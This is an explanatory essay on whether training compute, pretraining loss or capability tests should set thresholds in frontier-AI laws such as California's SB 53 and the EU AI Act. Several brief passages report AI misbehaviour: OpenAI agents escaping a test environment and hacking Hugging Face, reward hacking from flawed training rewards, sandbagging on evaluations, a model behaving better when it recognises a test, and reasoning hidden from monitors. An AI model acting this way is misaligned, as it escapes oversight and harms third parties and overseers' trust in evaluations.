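Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept that training compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

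Defenders of compute thresholds argue that the alternatives are worse at the start of the process. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can have precautions such as protection against theft in place during the run. A cloud company can check the figure from its own records without seeing the developer's code or data. Capability tests are more closely related to risk, but they take a good deal of expert work, and developers can choose convenient tests or make a model underperform on them. A developer that cuts compute to avoid a threshold will also get a weaker model if it uses the same methods.

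Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. This advantage fades as chips improve. They cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a given run falls tenfold in about seven years.

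They therefore want thresholds to act as a first filter that triggers notification and closer examination, and they want that examination to determine which safety measures a company has to keep. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with distinct functions. On this view, Hooker's observation that FLOP cannot measure risk is correct but not enough to reject the policy.

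The defence works better for harmless models above the threshold, which an evaluation can clear, than for dangerous models below it, which may never be evaluated. Heim and Koessler reply that post-training enhancements are unlikely to let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models. They suggest lowering a threshold by roughly a factor of 10 to allow for future enhancements. That would cover gains of the size estimated in 2024, but not larger gains from a change of method.

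They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, the opposite of what Hooker's criticism suggests. In their data, fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and the largest general case they knew of added 14%. Measuring compute again for every modified version would be a burden. The advice depends on fine-tuning continuing to use little compute. Neither the AI Act nor California's later law followed the advice.

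### Hooker's alternative

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year. Regulators would rank new models and examine the top 5% to 10%, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. They would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks the government had named. Compute would be at most one component. Biological models could have their own ranking. Regulators would then examine some models every year, whereas the American threshold covered none when she wrote.

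A percentile cutoff also has drawbacks. It selects the same share of models whether all of them are dangerous or none are, and many trivial releases would increase the number examined unless regulators defined which models to rank. A developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what competitors released. If the ranking were based on tests, someone would also have to test every candidate to decide which ones to examine.

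Heim and Koessler consider a different moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date. They want regulators to be able to change any rule by hand because it is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more small developers reach that capability, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them.

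Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of lacking nuance and misdescribing the laws, but all three reject compute as the sole basis for safety requirements and expect any fixed number to go out of date. They disagree about whether compute alone is good enough for initial screening. Heim and Koessler have the better argument for models that do not exist yet, since nobody can run Hooker's tests on them. Hooker's index makes more sense for finished models, including those below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends compute as an initial metric, but lists better data and new architectures among the factors that compute does not capture.

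### The California Report and the laws that followed

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the bill would also have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice.

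In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as an initial filter, if used at all. They repeated several of Hooker's points, such as the differences between language models and other kinds, and added that developers were moving compute from training to inference. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model. They preferred thresholds that match a law's purpose, such as test results for a law against misuse, but acknowledged that agreed tests were still lacking.

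They also warned against generic measures of a developer's size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. California nevertheless added a revenue test to Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

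Combining the two tests addresses one concern raised in the report, because a large company that merely experiments with AI stays outside the law. It does not address the concern about DeepSeek. At 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, V3 falls below the compute threshold, so the law would not cover it whatever the company's revenue. The legislature conceded in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. A state department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

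New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law or order | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
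| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

The European threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A fixed threshold can soon cover too many models, although Hooker had feared that thresholds would be decorative because they covered so few. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*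 (2025) was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

The US federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. The new order rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as both a response to AI-enabled attacks and a plan to promote innovation, and explains that a classified benchmarking process determines which models it covers. Judging models by tests is close to what Hooker recommended, but secret tests do not meet her demand that governments be open about the risks they have in mind. Testing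 also loses the early warning that Heim and Koessler valued, because officials can test only a model that exists, whereas Biden's order required companies to report while they were still planning a training run.

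## 2025 to December 2026: capability gains that training compute did not predict

The American and European thresholds date from when developers improved their models mainly by increasing pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which at first added little to a model's total training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American state law.

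### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A developer trains a reasoning model by starting with a pretrained model and giving it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to write out long chains of reasoning, spot its own mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind.

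At first these gains were cheap. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. With new techniques for later training, the same $2 million could have brought a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain up to GPT-4.5's performance. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

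A saving of this size is hard to repeat, because a developer that triples a $2 million reinforcement learning budget four times ends up spending $162 million, nearly as much as GPT-4.5's pretraining cost. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute.

Capability grew faster over the same period. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, a separate measure, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the index by company and finds that only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024, while Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the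 simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others credit the AI coding agents that had begun to help with research.

Longer reasoning also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it happens after training. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 10¹⁶, with no change in training compute. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of them on a low-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

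This is a strong objection to using training compute alone, but a weaker one to monitoring chips, because running a model at its high-compute setting for thousands of users still requires a large data centre.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Even without reinforcement learning, a model's loss does not reliably predict what it can do. In "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks" (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed another group's results from models of many sizes on 46 tasks. Performance improved predictably as loss fell on 39% of the tasks. On other tasks, it worsened with scale, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or followed no trend. Measuring loss on different text could also change the apparent trend.

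The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and a task that every small model fails cannot show a trend. Averages over many tasks are also more predictable than results on single tasks. The result therefore mostly casts doubt on forecasts of particular abilities, which are the forecasts regulators want.

Hooker argued more broadly in "On the Slow Death of Scaling", an essay from late 2025, that the relationship between training compute and performance had become uncertain and was changing quickly. She wrote that adding pretraining compute was bringing smaller returns, and that progress would increasingly come from other sources, including inference compute and synthetic data. She had a commercial interest in the argument, having by then left Cohere and co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up betting against ever-larger models.

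Events in 2026 support her on the first point and largely on the third. Her view of pretraining fits the years before she wrote better than the year after. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

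Pretraining thus revived within months of an essay on its decline. More FLOP did not necessarily cause the revival, because better data and algorithms also lower loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues, whose comparison of LSTMs and transformers appeared earlier, give a reason to doubt that a small developer with better algorithms can catch up with a large one. Previous research had estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10. Adding other innovations from the literature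 brought the total to less than 100. They could explain most of the rest, reaching a total of 6,930, only by assuming that some improvements are worth more at larger scale.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of that total. By their figures, the transformer's advantage grew by a factor of roughly 1.7 for every tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory with little compute would have gained little from the transformer and might not have noticed how good it was.

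Compute and algorithms may therefore make each other more valuable. That would support using compute as a measure, because a developer would need both to reach the frontier. A fixed FLOP threshold would still go out of date, because scale-dependent improvements lower the compute needed for a given capability once a developer is large enough to use them. The transformer's advantage at large scale is also an extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from many of the other innovations they tested varied little with scale.

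### Sacks, McCandlish and the lower threshold

How much compute the best models use became a public dispute in late 2026. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, but from June 2026 it recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that the lower threshold would burden small companies and independent developers, who could absorb the costs less easily than rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he placed the leading models near 10²⁷, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

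Sacks has a point about cost. At a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. If the law kept California's $500 million revenue test for its main duties, those duties would not apply to most of the companies Sacks has in mind.

On 4 December Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected faster progress as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. He acknowledged that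 the disclosure would help competitors. He also thought the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A FLOP threshold does favour efficiency, because if two models are equally capable, the one with the better algorithms is more likely to fall outside the law.

McCandlish cited a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, as an example of what the higher threshold had missed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the company. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,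 2026).

The example is weaker than McCandlish suggests. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the hack reportable. Legislators would probably also have to change the definition of an incident.

### Estimating compute from outside

Anthropic did not publish a total for any model, and "most" allows for exceptions. The largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement also doesn't fully specify which compute counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a developer can also use a great deal of compute to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learns. Whether a total includes that work could determine whether a model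 exceeds a compute threshold.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI training runs, revised his figures in a reply to backslashN. Working partly from what Anthropic earns per token sold, he had assumed that its Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3×10²⁵. His earlier estimate was apparently four times too high, enough to put the models on the wrong side of the American threshold. He chose the new figures to fit the disclosure, so they are no more directly observed than the old ones. For Fable 5 he uses a working figure of 3×10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of what Sacks gave for leading models.

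Anthropic had corrected such an estimate before. Willison (2025) reproduced a note in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said the company had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In both cases the developer had to reveal the number, although compute is often said to be easy to observe. An auditor with access to the developer's or its cloud provider's records could estimate compute much more accurately than a forum commenter.

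backslashN calls the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that would publish algorithmic advances and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. A cluster of 25,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026, can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. Nesov replies that the minimum compute for dangerous capabilities matters more than the average for Claude models. If Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

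Anthropic still relied on large amounts of compute. At the same H100 rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 1.4% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. But he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. A law could count a company's total research compute instead, but regulators could not tell from the total which of its models were dangerous.

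### Pretraining loss as a substitute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. He suggested that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. For a text of n tokens, the loss is the average surprise:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

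Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power L. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on the company's code, so if OpenAI used natural logarithms, its perplexity is about 2.1. On average, the model would then be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Loss has a clear advantage over FLOP because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as compute. It also summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than most benchmarks, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki hopes it can give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Findings by Lourie and colleagues suggest the warning would be vague, because a lower loss does not show which abilities have improved.

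Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and setting out three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

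| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
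| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. A compute limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's best examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when reinforcement learning was new. Loss tracked capability more closely in 2026. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability score for seven of Anthropic's models from June onwards, and in 20 of the 21 possible pairs the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the August internal model, which scores below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. This gives Pachocki some support, although both figures improved over time at one company and might have moved together for other reasons. The change in score for a given change in loss is also unstable. METR found no acceleration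 in the capability index to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

The losses in the table also cannot be used to compare the two companies. OpenAI's figures are three or four times higher than Anthropic's because the companies used different test texts. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would solve the tokenizer problem, but the laboratories would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

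Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the pretraining loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train partly on a different objective, or leave the test text in a different format from the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To make a model look weaker on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, which an auditor could more easily detect.

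The third is that a cap on pretraining could lead laboratories to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan supports this argument with results from an automated audit of four Claude models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell as the base models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

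This is thin evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the audit. The audit also compares base models of different strength, but testing the argument requires comparing lighter and heavier reinforcement learning on the same base model. Stronger pretraining carries a risk too, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models improve as well.

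### Measuring the finished model

A capability index avoids several objections to compute and loss because it covers reinforcement learning and can include longer reasoning. But testers can calculate it only after training, and the result depends on how hard they try. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so its scores for the two companies' models are not directly comparable. An average can also hide a dangerous speciality, because a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at designing pathogens would get an unremarkable score.

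Kaplan therefore wants laboratories to keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, who could test models before release. California's government is considering similar access. The recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would allow earlier capability tests.

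A rule based on several measures would need to specify which one triggers a pause when they disagree. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score.
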